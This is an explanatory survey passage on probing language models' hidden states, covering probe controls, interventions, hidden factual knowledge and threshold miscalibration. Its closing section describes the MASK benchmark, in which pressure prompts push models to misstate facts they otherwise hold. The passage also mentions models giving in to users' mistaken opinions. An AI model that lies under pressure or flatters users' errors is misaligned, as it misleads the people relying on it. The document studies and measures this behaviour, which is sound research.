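Even a probe that does detect truth may be using information that has no effect on the model's answers. Suppose a model's final hidden state had only two numbers, and was (3, 5) for valid conclusions and (−3, 5) for invalid ones. A probe that used the first number would always be right. But if the model computed its preference for YES over NO from the second number alone, it would answer YES every time.

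More generally, suppose the logit margin is $m = \mathbf{u}^{\top}\mathbf{h}$ for some fixed weights $\mathbf{u}$. Moving the hidden state a distance $\alpha$ in the direction $\mathbf{d}$ changes the margin by

$$\Delta m = \alpha\,\mathbf{u}^{\top}\mathbf{d}$$

If the two directions are perpendicular, this is zero, no matter how accurately a probe can read $\mathbf{d}$. This formula applies only near the end of the model. Earlier hidden states pass through many more layers, so usually the only way to find out whether information in them matters is to change it and see whether the output changes.

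A hidden state can contain information that the model does not use for its current answer. The information may be a by-product of reading the text, or the model may need it for a later word. A powerful probe can also compute something that the model never computes. For example, a large enough classifier could learn to add two numbers from their digits, so its success would not show that the model had worked out the sum.

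A complex probe may extract information from a hidden state that the model itself can't use. Yetman compares this to getting stuck on a scavenger hunt. Somebody cleverer may be able to follow the clues, but if a child can follow them, you probably can too. Researchers therefore prefer simple probes, whose success suggests that the model's later layers could also use the information but doesn't show that they do.

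### Rules that fit and rules that guide

Philosophers of language had a similar argument about grammar. Quine (1970), in *Methodological reflections on current linguistic theory*, distinguished rules that fit behaviour, which is "a matter of true description", from rules that guide it, which is "a matter of cause and effect". A falling stone fits the law of gravity without being guided by it. For Quine, a rule guides people only if they know it and can state it.

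Chomsky and his followers held a view between the two, that speakers follow rules they cannot state. Quine asked what evidence there could be for this. Two different grammars may allow exactly the same sentences. Both then fit everything speakers say and accept, so it is hard to see what would make one of them the grammar speakers really have.

In 1981, the philosopher Gareth Evans imagined a language with ten names and ten predicates, which combine to make 100 sentences. One theory of what a speaker knows lists the meanings of all 100 sentences separately. Another gives a meaning to each name and each predicate, plus a rule for combining them. Every sentence has the same meaning under both theories, but the theories suggest different things about the speaker's mind. If one inner state underlies the speaker's grasp of a name, an injury could destroy the understanding of all ten sentences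 containing that name and leave the other 90 intact. A speaker who learned a new name from a few sentences should also understand it in the rest. We would expect neither pattern if the speaker had memorized the sentences one by one.

Martin Davies developed this idea in 1987, proposing that wherever a theory derives several results from one principle, the speaker should have one state that causes the corresponding pieces of understanding. This offers a reply to Quine's demand for evidence, because grammars that fit the same sentences can still make different predictions about learning and loss.

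Like one of Quine's fitting rules, a probe can describe the hidden states correctly without identifying a cause of the model's behaviour. Evans's remedy also applies here. One such test is to alter the hidden states in the Canberra example and then ask where parliament meets. A fuller test would check that a whole family of related answers changes while answers about Australia's wildlife stay the same. Researchers are better placed than Evans was because they can alter a model's states directly, while he had to imagine how a speaker might lose a word.

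The parallel with Quine's rival grammars is incomplete. Those grammars matched what speakers did, but a probe's readings may not match the model's outputs at all, as with the model that always answered YES. A probe also usually detects a single piece of information, such as whether a statement is true, whereas a grammar is a system of rules. Even if that information guided the model's answers, we would still not know the rules by which the model uses it.

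### Random labels

The simplest worry about a probe is that it has memorized its training examples. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check for probes that identify parts of speech. The researcher gives each word a random tag and keeps it fixed, so that "walk" might count as an adjective wherever it appears. A probe can learn these tags only by memorizing words. The difference between its two scores is its selectivity:

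$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the random task}$$

If a probe scores 97% on the real tags and 95% on the random ones, the 97% is weak evidence that it found grammar. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between the two scores selectivity. They found that simple linear probes were more selective than larger ones at about the same accuracy. They also found that one layer of ELMo, an early language model, gave about the same accuracy as random representations but much higher selectivity.

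The control's usefulness depends on how its random labels are assigned. If every statement gets its own independent random label, no probe can predict the labels of new statements better than chance. *Refit the Probe* (2026) reports a control of roughly this kind on a parity task, where the model tracks whether a count is odd or even. The real probes scored almost 100% and the control probes 50%. This result helps to rule out errors such as test examples leaking into the training set, but it is little evidence of which feature the real probes used.

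*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes a more targeted control. Its probes predicted success or failure from a hidden state, and success was more common at some positions than at others. A probe could therefore do well just by recognizing the position. To check for this, the researchers shuffled the labels among hidden states at the same position, which kept each position's success rate but broke any other link between hidden states and labels. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat their shuffled controls, by an average AUC of 0.28 in one model and 0.26 in another.

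Critics have found problems with the original control task. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the comparison is unnatural because a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb in English but has only one tag in the random task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy dropped substantially when the hidden states came from a random model instead of a trained one. Control accuracy therefore depends on both the probe's ability to memorize and how easy the hidden states make memorizing.

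A probe can have high selectivity without detecting the property it was meant to detect. The early probes that ignored the word "not" would probably have passed a random-label test, because they had learned something real about cities and countries, though not whether the statements were true. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, therefore goes too far in taking high selectivity to indicate that the hidden states encode the property in question.

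### Visible features of the text

Probes can also pick up on the wording of the prompt. If the false statements in a dataset mention Australia more often than the true ones, a classifier trained on the words alone can exploit the difference. Researchers can train such a classifier and compare its accuracy with the probe's.

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, ran a variant of this check. Their probes used a model's hidden state at the end of a question to predict whether the model would answer correctly. For the check, they replaced each question with "This text discusses" followed by a list of the question's names and nouns, and ran the model on that text. Probes then used the resulting hidden states to predict whether the model would answer the original question correctly.

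On three sets of factual questions, these probes kept between 54% and 75% of the original probes' advantage over chance. Much of the signal therefore came from the subject of the question, and a probe may learn that questions about a famous film are easier than questions about an obscure one. The same was true of MATH, which contains competition problems where words such as "eigenvalue" are clues to the difficulty. On GSM1K, which contains arithmetic word problems, the names and nouns did not help.

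This is a weaker control than a classifier trained on the words themselves, because the model still processes the list and may add information, such as how familiar a name is. Good performance shows that the probe doesn't need sentence structure, but it doesn't rule out a contribution from the model.

### Another model's hidden states

Ashuach and colleagues tested whether a model's hidden states carry information about its own success that other models' hidden states lack. They used Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. For example, one probe might predict Qwen's success from Qwen's hidden states, and another might predict it from Llama's hidden states on the same questions. If the two probes are equally accurate, the signal probably reflects how hard the questions are rather than information found only in Qwen's hidden states.

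On the full test sets, probes on a model's own states did not reliably predict its success better than probes on another model's states. On factual questions, the two did about equally well for two of the three models. Gemma's own states did predict its success better, but they were also unusually good at predicting the other models' success, so Gemma may simply represent questions better. On mathematics, a model's own states gave no advantage.

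Ashuach and colleagues suspected that agreement between the models was hiding an effect. Any two of the models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones. An invented set of 100 questions shows why this matters:

| | Model B right | Model B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model A right | 50 | 10 |
| Model A wrong | 10 | 30 |

Suppose models A and B are either both right or both wrong on 80 out of 100 questions, and only one of them is right on the other 20. A probe on B's states predicts perfectly when B will be right, but uses no information about A. If we use its predictions for A as well, they are correct on 80 questions. A probe on A's own states could pick up real private information about A and still do no better overall. But on the 20 questions where the models differ, the probe on B is wrong about A every time.

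The researchers therefore kept the probes they had trained on all the questions but scored them only on those where one model was right and the other wrong. On factual questions, a model's own states now gave better predictions than other models' states in all nine combinations of model and dataset, by about 5%. The advantage was close to zero in the early layers and became reliable from about layer 10 to 15. On mathematical questions, the other models' states still did as well or better.

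Ashuach and colleagues suggest that recalling a fact depends on what a particular model has stored, while any model that reads a calculation can detect how difficult it is. This explanation fits the results, but the researchers did not test it by changing any hidden states.

The advantage is small, and the probes did poorly on these questions in absolute terms. In a later analysis that added a larger model, Qwen-3-32B, the statistically significant advantages on factual questions ranged from 0.015 to 0.034 in AUC, averaged over layers. The 5% seems to be the share of the remaining distance to a perfect score that the advantage covers. For Gemma on one set of trivia questions, an advantage of 0.034 covered 6.8% of that distance. This implies an AUC of about 0.50 for the best rival probe and 0.53 for Gemma's own.

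Scoring only the disagreements may also exaggerate the advantage because, as in the invented example, anything a probe has learned about the other model's success lowers its score. The same trivia figures imply that the rival probe fell slightly below chance at the best layer, to about 0.48, so part of the gap may come from the rival probe being misled. But it could only be misled this way if it had picked up something specific to the other model, which is still evidence that models have private information about their own success.

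This control is better suited to claims that a model has special access to whether it will succeed than to claims about ordinary knowledge. If probes can recover the fact that Paris is in France from both Llama and Qwen, the most likely explanation is that both models have learned it. Qwen's knowledge of the fact is no reason to deny that Llama knows it too.

### Changing the hidden state

None of these controls shows that a model uses the information a probe finds. To test that, researchers have to change the hidden state and see how the output changes. Yetman describes a clear success with Othello-GPT, a model that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello. A simple probe could detect from its hidden states whether each square was empty or held by the current player or the opponent. Researchers then added a vector to the hidden states to flip one square from the opponent's to the current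 player's, and the model's predictions changed to match the altered board.

The model did not always depend on this information. Late in a game, when nearly every empty square is a legal move, it often computed its next move before computing the state of the board. A model can therefore use the same information for some answers but not others.

The truth directions that Ying and colleagues found had weaker effects. They asked 1,024 factual questions of Llama-3.1-8B and subtracted the log probability of a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name, from that of the right answer. They then shifted the model's hidden states along one direction at a time. Directions specific to one kind of truth increased the difference by 0.05 on average, which raises the odds of the right answer over the wrong one by about 5%. The direction that worked for every kind of truth reduced the difference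 by 0.07.

The general direction may thus be good for reading truth without being part of what makes the model answer truthfully. As another possible explanation, Ying and colleagues note that they found the general direction partly from examples in which the model gave in to a user's mistaken opinion, and that the direction specific to those examples did even more harm. The pushes mostly changed the model's confidence and did not reliably turn wrong answers into right ones.

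If changing a state has no effect, the model may still be using a second copy of the information. After Ying and colleagues removed their best general truth direction, they could fit another. They repeated this until they had five accurate, perpendicular directions, so deleting one would have left the other four. Researchers who delete a direction should therefore train a new probe to check that the information is gone, the step named in the title of *Refit the Probe*.

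A change in the output can mislead too, since damaging a hidden state may disturb many things at once. Davies, Jiang and Zhai (2023), in *Competence-Based Analysis of Language Models*, built a measure of competence that takes this into account. They trained probes to detect 14 relations between words, such as being a kind of something or being part of it. They then altered a hidden state slightly, so that the probe read a relation differently, and let the model finish its computation. If the task is to complete "orangutans are" with a word like "primates", changing the "kind of" relation should change the answer, and changing the "part of" relation should not. Their score is the average similarity between what the model does and what a competent speaker would do:

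$$C = \mathbb{E}\Big[S\big(M(x \mid do(z)),\; G(x \mid do(z))\big)\Big]$$

$M$ is the model's output on prompt $x$ after the change $z$, $G$ is the output that the correct account of the task predicts, and $S$ is their similarity from 0 to 1. Two older models, BERT and RoBERTa, had almost identical accuracy (about 31%), but BERT scored 0.381 for competence and RoBERTa scored 0.334. A model that reacted equally to every change would score 0.07.

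The score therefore detects a difference that accuracy does not, but it also has the probe's weaknesses. If a probe has learned a visible cue instead of the relation, the researchers will alter the cue. Davies and colleagues also treat the 13 other relations as equally irrelevant to each task, which they acknowledge is a simplification.

### Probe accuracy as a measure of competence

He, Nie and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects*, treat the probe's score as a measure of linguistic competence. They trained probes on six models to tell good sentences from bad ones in pairs such as "Mice are hurting a waiter" and "Mice was hurting a waiter". On syntax the probes scored 97%, while the models scored 56.1% when asked which sentence was better. The researchers conclude that the models' competence exceeds their performance, and suggest that probing could serve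 as a "reliable ground truth" for competence.

They did include one control. They replaced each sentence's hidden state with a fixed random vector, trained a probe on those vectors, and used its score $R$ to adjust the real probe's score $P$:

$$\text{adjusted score} = P\left(1 + \frac{0.5 - R}{0.5}\right) = 2P(1-R)$$

If the probe scores 0.5 on the random vectors, its score of 0.97 on the hidden states stays the same. If it scores 0.6 on them, the 0.97 drops to 0.78. This adjustment guards against a probe that succeeds by recognizing repeated sentences. It cannot detect whether the probe relies on visible words, because the random vectors contain no information about the words. Hidden states from an untrained copy of the model would be a stricter comparison, since they still depend on the text.

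Another result supports their interpretation. Training the models to follow instructions improved their answers to questions about grammar but hardly changed the probe scores, as we would expect if the models already knew the grammar but had trouble with the questions. However, such training would also not affect a probe that relied on visible words. The probes also had labelled examples to learn from, while the prompts contained none, so the gap of about 41 points is partly due to this extra help.

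The more serious problem is that He and colleagues did not alter any hidden states. Their probes read the last token of each sentence, where the model is about to predict what comes next, and information about an earlier wrong verb may be of little use for that prediction. The probe's 97% score is good evidence that the hidden states distinguish grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. But competence is supposed to explain what a system can do, and the experiment does not connect this difference in hidden states to anything the models do.

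Researchers could intervene on the hidden state to test whether the model uses the information a probe finds. They could change the state after "Mice" so that the probe reads it as singular, then see whether the model prefers "was" to "are". If it did so across many nouns and verbs, and still understood the sentences, that would be evidence that its grammatical choices depend on that information.

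## Measuring the gap between what is encoded and what is said

The gap between what a model encodes and what it says is the difference between two scores, so it depends on how researchers measure each one. A model's printed answers, the probabilities behind them and its hidden states can each give a different estimate of what it knows. Two studies of small models seem to disagree about the gap. In one, the models encoded 40% more factual knowledge than they expressed. In the other, most of a verdict that seemed hidden was already present in the model's output scores.

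### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define knowledge of a fact as the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. For each question, they pair every correct answer with every plausible incorrect one and calculate

$$K = \frac{\text{pairs in which the correct answer scores higher}}{\text{all pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer}}$$

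$K$ depends on how the researcher scores the answers. An external score uses only the probabilities the model gives to output tokens, while an internal score can also use hidden states. A model counts as having hidden knowledge of a set of facts if some internal score gives a higher average $K$ than every external score, by a margin too large to be chance.

Suppose researchers ask the model in the Canberra example for Australia's capital and score five candidate answers:

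| Answer | Output probability | Probe score |
|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Canberra (correct) | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Melbourne | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Perth | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Brisbane | 0.02 | 0.04 |

Pairing the right answer, Canberra, with each of the four wrong ones gives four pairs. Output probability ranks Canberra above Melbourne, Perth and Brisbane but below Sydney, so $K$ is 3/4. The probe ranks Canberra above all four, so $K$ is 1, which Gekhman and colleagues count as full knowledge. The probe's $K$ is 33% higher, which is the relative gap.

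$K$ resembles AUC but compares only answers to the same question, so recognizing which questions are easy does not raise a probe's score. $K$ also counts ties as failures, while AUC counts them as half successes.

A probe can have a perfect $K$ and still reject the right answer. The probe in the table gives Canberra only 0.40, so with a cut-off of 0.5 it would reject all five cities. Gekhman and colleagues found a similar case when they asked Gemma-2-9B which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine called the B58, and the model gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" only 0.012. There were two correct answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four incorrect ones, which makes eight pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer. Output probability ranked the correct answer higher in three of these pairs, and the probe did so in all eight. But the probe gave "Volvo Buses"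 only 0.465 and "Volvo" 0.080, so with a cut-off of 0.5 it would have rejected both.

### A thousand attempts at each question

Gekhman and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B on roughly 1,700 questions about whom a person is married to, which company makes a product, which label represents a musician, or who wrote a book. Each question has a single answer that is hard to guess. For every question, they generated one answer from each model by greedy decoding and another 1,000 by random sampling, then used a fourth model to compare these with a reference answer. The reference answer was not among the samples for 64% of the questions, so they added it to the candidate answers.

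The three external scores were the probability of producing the answer, the same probability adjusted for the answer's length, and P(True). P(True) is the probability that the model gives the reply that means "correct" when it is shown a question with a proposed answer and asked whether the answer is correct.

The internal score came from a linear probe trained on 2,000 other questions, all of which the model had answered correctly. For each question, the probe was trained on the model's right answer and a wrong answer sampled with more randomness. If the training set had included questions the model couldn't answer, the probe might have learned to detect whether the model knew the subject instead of which answer was right.

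The probe had a higher average $K$ than the best external score in all 12 combinations of model and question type. The relative gap averaged 40%, for example a $K of 0.70 rather than 0.50$. It was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. P(True) was the best external score every time. Llama's gap was small because P(True) came close to the probe, while the other two external scores were much further behind. The models could often identify a right answer that they were unlikely to produce.

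For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. For 9% of all questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every wrong candidate even though the model had never produced it. This figure falls to 7.2% if we count only cases where no correct answer had appeared in any wording and the model gave the reference answer a probability below 1%. Gekhman and colleagues compare these cases to having a word on the tip of the tongue, and mention Chomsky's distinction between competence and performance.

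The probe could pick out these answers only because the researchers had supplied them. When the probe chose among answers the models produced themselves, accuracy rose from 21.2% with greedy decoding to 23.7%. Adding the reference answer to the candidates raised it to 32.0%. Someone who doesn't already have the right answer can therefore recover only a little of the hidden knowledge this way.

The probe may also have responded partly to the form of an answer. The right answers in its training set all matched the reference wording, while the wrong ones came from very random sampling, which tends to produce untidy text. A probe that gave higher scores to tidy, standard names would favour the reference answer whether or not the model knew it. This probably doesn't explain the whole result, because many of the wrong candidates in the test were tidy names too. A classifier trained only on the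 wording of the answers would show how much of the result is due to form.

A preference for likely answers, on the other hand, would have worked against the finding. The probe could have learned this preference because the right answers in training were the ones the model was most inclined to give. But a probe that had learned only this would have ranked an answer the model never produced near the bottom.

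### A shifted threshold

Villuri and colleagues examined where a model's verdict is lost between the hidden states and the printed answer. Their model that always answered YES was Qwen3-0.6B (0.6 billion parameters). They gave it 600 valid conclusions, made by writing out 30 logical structures on 20 topics each. They also made an invalid version of each conclusion with a single edit, usually one that reversed its meaning, for 1,200 items in total. For each structure, they trained the probe on the other 29 and then tested it on that one.

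The probe's AUC was 0.964, but the logit margin between YES and NO had an AUC of 0.887 with no training and no access to hidden states. Most of the information about validity had therefore reached the output scores, and was lost only when the program turned those scores into a word.

For example, suppose three valid conclusions have margins of 4.2, 3.6 and 3.0, and three invalid ones have margins of 3.3, 2.5 and 2.1. The program prints YES whenever the margin is above zero, so it prints YES for all six and is right about three. Yet the valid conclusion has the larger margin in eight of the nine pairs of a valid and an invalid conclusion, which is an AUC of 0.89. If the program printed YES only for margins above 2.9, it would be right about five of the six.

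The real margins were similar. All 1,200 were positive, and their average was 4.6 standard deviations above zero. Villuri and colleagues fitted a new threshold on 29 structures, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for every structure. The fitted threshold, about 2.93, raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Placing the threshold at the median margin did equally well without any labels, but only because half the conclusions were valid. If all had been valid, that method would still have rejected half.

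Putting four worked examples in the prompt raised accuracy to 81.4%. On the same items, the average margin fell from 4.64 standard deviations above zero without the examples to 0.01 with them, so the model now answered NO to about half of the items. The AUC rose only from 0.880 to 0.893. The examples therefore helped mainly by shifting the margins so that they fell on both sides of zero, and did little to help the model tell valid conclusions from invalid ones.

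Letting the model reason at length before answering raised accuracy to 90.2%, well above what any threshold on the original margins could achieve. The reasoning probably added computation, as it did in the tests described earlier.

The position of the margins depended heavily on the prompt. Villuri and colleagues tested 90 combinations of five models with various question phrasings and pairs of answer words. Accuracy fell as the average margin moved away from zero, with a rank correlation of −0.93, while the AUC of the margins varied much less. An accuracy of 50% on a single phrasing may therefore reflect the phrasing more than the model.

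The probe's success also overstates how well the model tracks logical validity. A probe still reached 0.817 when the model was given only the conclusion, compared with 0.962 when it was also given the premises. Many of the invalid conclusions were negated sentences, which can sound implausible by themselves. The difference was much larger when the edit only swapped who did what to whom (0.592 without the premises and 0.915 with them), so the hidden states did contain some information about whether the conclusion followed.

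### Miscalibration, concealment and absence

Villuri and colleagues propose three diagnoses for a model whose answers reveal nothing about the correct verdict. Two measurements separate them:

| Diagnosis | AUC of the logit margin | AUC of the probe | What should recover the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibration | High | High | A new threshold |
| Concealment | Near 0.5 | High | Access to hidden states |
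| Absence | Low | Low | Neither |

In miscalibration, the output scores rank the cases well but all fall on the same side of the threshold. In concealment, which need not be deliberate, the hidden states contain the verdict but the output scores do not reflect it. In absence, the probe finds no more of the verdict than the little that is in the output scores. The logic task was mostly a case of miscalibration, but the probe beat the margin by 0.076, which is a small amount of concealment.

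Some of the invalid conclusions in the logic task sounded implausible even without the premises, so the researchers also built a maze task without this clue. An ant starts at the origin of a grid and follows instructions such as "move 3 units left". The model must classify a proposed final position as correct or incorrect. Every wrong position was the true endpoint of some other path, so the position alone gave no clue, and a probe given only the position scored exactly 0.500.

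Qwen3-0.6B again answered YES every time. On paths of four to six steps, its margin had an AUC of 0.538 and the probe 0.581, so the diagnosis was absence. This is good evidence that the method doesn't detect knowledge that isn't there, but weaker evidence that the model can't follow the ant, because it had to answer at once and might have succeeded if it could write down each position. The paper's abstract uses a safer term for this outcome, "undetected".

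On paths of two or three steps, the margin scored 0.587 and the probe 0.704. Relative to the chance level of 0.5, the output scores contained less than half of the signal the probe found, compared with about five-sixths on the logic task. Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of what earlier work called hidden knowledge is already in the logits, which fits their logic results but not their result on these paths.

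Two other failures in the study do not fit the three diagnoses. When the researchers replaced YES and NO with arbitrary letters, the 4-billion-parameter model's margin had an AUC of 0.03 in one arrangement, which means it ranked nearly every pair in the wrong order, an error that no threshold can correct. The 8-billion-parameter model's margin ranked pairs very well, with an AUC of 0.980, but 113 of its 1,200 written answers contained neither YES nor NO. This reduced its accuracy to 84.8%, below the 4-billion model's 93.2%. Applying a fitted threshold to its margins instead gave 94.2%.

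### Why one gap is large and the other thin

A shifted threshold cannot explain any of the gap that Gekhman and colleagues found, because $K$, like AUC, depends only on the order of the scores. Their study therefore has no equivalent of the improvement from 50% to 81%. It is fairer to compare their gap with the amount by which the probe beat the logit margin.

| Model and task | Output scores (AUC) | Probe (AUC) | Relative gap |
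|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, logic | 0.887 | 0.964 | 9% |
| 8B, logic | 0.980 | 0.989 | 1% |
| 0.6B, short mazes | 0.587 | 0.704 | 20% |

The 8-billion model is about the size of those Gekhman and colleagues tested, but its gap is 1%, while theirs averaged 40%. Task difficulty accounts for some of this difference. An output score of 0.980 leaves a probe almost no room to do better, whereas the short mazes left a lot of room and produced a larger gap. The factual questions were also hard, since greedy decoding answered only about a fifth correctly. Large gaps may be most common on tasks a model has partly mastered.

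The 40% gap is between the probe and the best external score, which was always P(True). P(True) already lets the model check a proposed answer, so the added difficulty of recalling a name rather than checking one explains less of the gap than it might seem to.

P(True) may still have understated what the output scores contained. Gekhman and colleagues used a prompt in which A stood for "correct" and B for "incorrect", and measured the probability of A. Villuri and colleagues found that arbitrary letters could scramble or even reverse a model's ranking. P(True) did too well for its ranking to have been reversed throughout, but it might have done better with YES and NO in place of the letters. The probe also learned from 2,000 questions with labelled answers, while the P(True) prompt contained no worked examples. This advantage may not have mattered much, because examples barely improved the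 ranking on the logic task.

Errors in the labels probably don't explain the gap. Villuri and colleagues knew which conclusions were valid because they had constructed them. Gekhman and colleagues relied on another model's judgement, but they checked 1,080 of its decisions by hand and estimated its accuracy at over 99%. The model was least reliable on questions about manufacturers, where about 9% of the answers it accepted were wrong. Such errors could change whether the probe gets a perfect score on a particular question, but they are unlikely to give it an advantage in all 12 comparisons.

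A more serious concern is that visible features of the answers can also predict correctness. When Villuri and colleagues had models write their own conclusions, ten features such as length and formatting predicted correctness better than the hidden states did. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the features reached an AUC of 0.947, compared with 0.818 for the hidden states. The models often failed by writing fragments, which anyone can spot without a probe. The short names in the factual study contain fewer visible clues to correctness, though they may still contain some.

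Other recent work also finds that hidden states add little once the baseline is strong. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, combined the prompt, the answer's text, its probabilities and its consistency across repeated attempts into one predictor of errors. Adding hidden states raised the AUC by about 0.004 when models had to recall cybersecurity identifiers and by 0.039 on multiple-choice questions. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found that hidden states improved on predictions from the prompt alone by about three percentage points or less. Both studies compared answers to different questions, so a baseline could do well by detecting which questions were hard. They provide only indirect evidence about ranking answers to a single question.

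In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) ranked answers to the same question using a score based on the average difference between the hidden states for right and wrong answers in fifty examples. On two sets of factual questions, this score beat the probability of each answer by up to 32 points. But that probability is a weak baseline, since P(True) outperformed it in every comparison in the study by Gekhman and colleagues. The paper's later title, *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*, suggests a much more cautious conclusion.

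These results suggest that task difficulty and the choice of baseline explain much of the disagreement, though nobody has measured how much. A repeat of the factual study could test this by using plain words instead of letters, adding worked examples to the P(True) prompt, and including a classifier that uses only the answers' wording. If the probe still outperformed the alternatives by a wide margin, the case for hidden factual knowledge would be much stronger.

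### Repairing a factual answer

Moving one threshold cannot fix wrong answers to open questions. The threshold on the logic task worked for every item because the model was always choosing between the same two words. With open questions, the right answer and the wrong answers competing with it change from one question to the next.

Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, tried a repair specific to each question. They looked for cases in which the first token of the right answer was detectable in the middle layers but another token ranked first at the end. They then edited the final hidden state to support the right token as strongly as it typically does when the model succeeds. In most of the models they studied, this put the right token first in more than half of the failures.

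The researchers had to know the right answer to make the edit, so it can help them study errors but not correct them when the model is in use. Even with the edit, most of the full answers were still wrong. A model can begin a name correctly and then complete it as somebody else's. Evidence that a token can be detected in the hidden states, that the model can be made to choose it, or that the full answer is correct is therefore not enough to establish the other two.

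### What the small models leave open

Gekhman and colleagues tested no model larger than 9 billion parameters, because scoring 1,000 answers to every question takes so much computing. They also used only one wording of each question, although their full definition averages $K$ over all its phrasings. Villuri and colleagues tested models of up to 8 billion parameters, on artificial tasks in English. Neither team altered the hidden states to see whether the models used the information the probes had found.

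In the logic study, the probe's advantage over the output scores shrank from 0.076 at 0.6 billion parameters to 0.010 at 4 billion and 0.008 at 8 billion. Extending this trend to the largest models would be rash, because both scores were close to the maximum by 4 billion. A harder task might have shown a different trend.

Behavioural tests suggest that larger models also have trouble retrieving facts. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could usually supply it after reading the passage that led up to it. They counted it as known only if the model could usually answer four questions about it, two of which asked about it in reverse. For example, a model might be able to say where Oasis played its first gig, but not which famous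 band first played at that club.

The strongest models encoded 95% to 98% of the facts but could not recall 25% to 33% of them without reasoning first. With reasoning, models could recall 40% to 65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly. The standard for recall is deliberately stricter than the standard for encoding. A model must succeed on all four questions to show recall but in only one helpful context to show encoding, so some gap would appear even if its recall were only slightly unreliable.

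Calderon and colleagues suggest that the right prompt might bring out knowledge that seems to be available only inside a model. Their results make this plausible for many facts, but the researchers didn't examine hidden states. Their suggestion also has to account for the answers that never appeared in 1,000 attempts. Those attempts all used the same prompt, so another prompt might have worked.

### Whether correct answers have stable internal support

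A correct answer can also mislead us about what a model knows. In *Do Correct Answers Have Stable Latent Knowledge Support?*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) asked whether the hidden state behind an answer stays much the same when the question changes form. They tested 16 models, ranging from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, on 4,411 facts and mathematical problems. They reworded each question, changed its format, added context and translated it, for a total of 76,766 prompts.

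Translating a question into French shifts the hidden states for every question in a similar way. The researchers therefore estimated the shift that all the questions shared and removed it. They then divided what was left by the typical distance between two different items of the same kind. If $D$ is the result, their main measure is

$$\text{stability} = \frac{1}{1+D}$$

A question scores 1 if its hidden state does not move when its form changes, and 0.5 if the state moves as far as the typical distance between two different facts. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 0.407 on factual questions, so changing a question's form often moved the state further than changing the fact would.

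For questions that Qwen2.5-7B answered correctly in their original form, its accuracy on forms that the researchers had not used to measure stability was 83.8% when stability was high and 66.3% when it was low. A single correct answer is therefore better evidence of knowledge when the hidden state behind it is stable. But stability does not indicate whether a belief is true, because a model can represent a false one just as consistently.

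Larger models were often more accurate without being more stable. Between the 14-billion-parameter and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, average accuracy rose from 0.784 to 0.811, while stability fell from 0.545 to 0.480.

Shi and colleagues also intervened on the hidden states, which neither of the studies of hidden knowledge did. They ran a model on a changed form of a question and replaced its hidden state at the last token with the one from the original form. In the last quarter of the layers, this recovered the right answer 87% of the time, compared with 7% when the replacement came from a different question of the same kind. The late hidden states therefore affect the answer and contain information about the particular question. However, a state so close to the output may already contain the choice of answer, so the experiment doesn't show that the model stores the fact there.

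Measuring stability adds only a little to what a tester can learn from the outputs. When the researchers predicted which answers would fail when the question was asked in a new form, adding their two stability measures to a strong set of output features raised the AUC from 0.715 to 0.733 for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 0.599 to 0.615 for the 3-billion-parameter version. A tester without access to hidden states can get much of the same information by asking the question in several forms. Anyone who reports a probe's result should also test the probe on several forms of the question, because a result from one wording may not hold for another.

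## Judging a claim about honesty

When a model's hidden states favour Canberra but it answers "Sydney", it may have made a performance error, or it may be lying. A lie has to contradict what the model believes, so even a true statement can be a lie:

| | The model says "Canberra" | The model says "Sydney" |
|---|---|---|
| It believes Canberra is the capital | Honest and correct | A lie |
| It believes Sydney is the capital | A lie that happens to be true | An honest mistake |

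To judge a model's honesty, an evaluator needs evidence of what the model believes, as well as whether its answers are right or wrong.

### Asking with and without pressure

Developers have often treated tests of accuracy as tests of honesty, which makes a model look more honest whenever it learns more facts. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, measured the two separately. They collected 1,500 examples, each built around a checkable fact such as the US poverty rate in 2020, which was 11.4%. Every example includes a pressure prompt, which gives the model a reason to misstate the fact. Some of these prompts request a document, such as a press statement, that could mislead a real audience. The test has three steps:

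1. Give the model the pressure prompt and record what it states, $S$.
2. Ask about the same fact three times without pressure. For yes-or-no facts, ask two indirect questions as well. If the answers agree, record them as the model's belief, $B$. If they conflict, record that it has no belief.
3. Compare $S$ with $B$, and $B$ with the truth, $T$. The model has lied if $S \neq B$, and its belief is inaccurate if $B \neq T$.

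A model has lied if it gives the poverty rate as 11.4% in every neutral answer but writes "below 5%" in a press statement. A model that gives 4% in both the neutral answers and the press statement is wrong but honest.

Belief here means the answer a model gives consistently when it isn't under pressure, which is close to the dispositional account. The method works only if the pressure prompt doesn't change that belief. Ren and colleagues therefore excluded prompts that mentioned new evidence, because such a prompt might change the belief, and the model's false statement would then be sincere.

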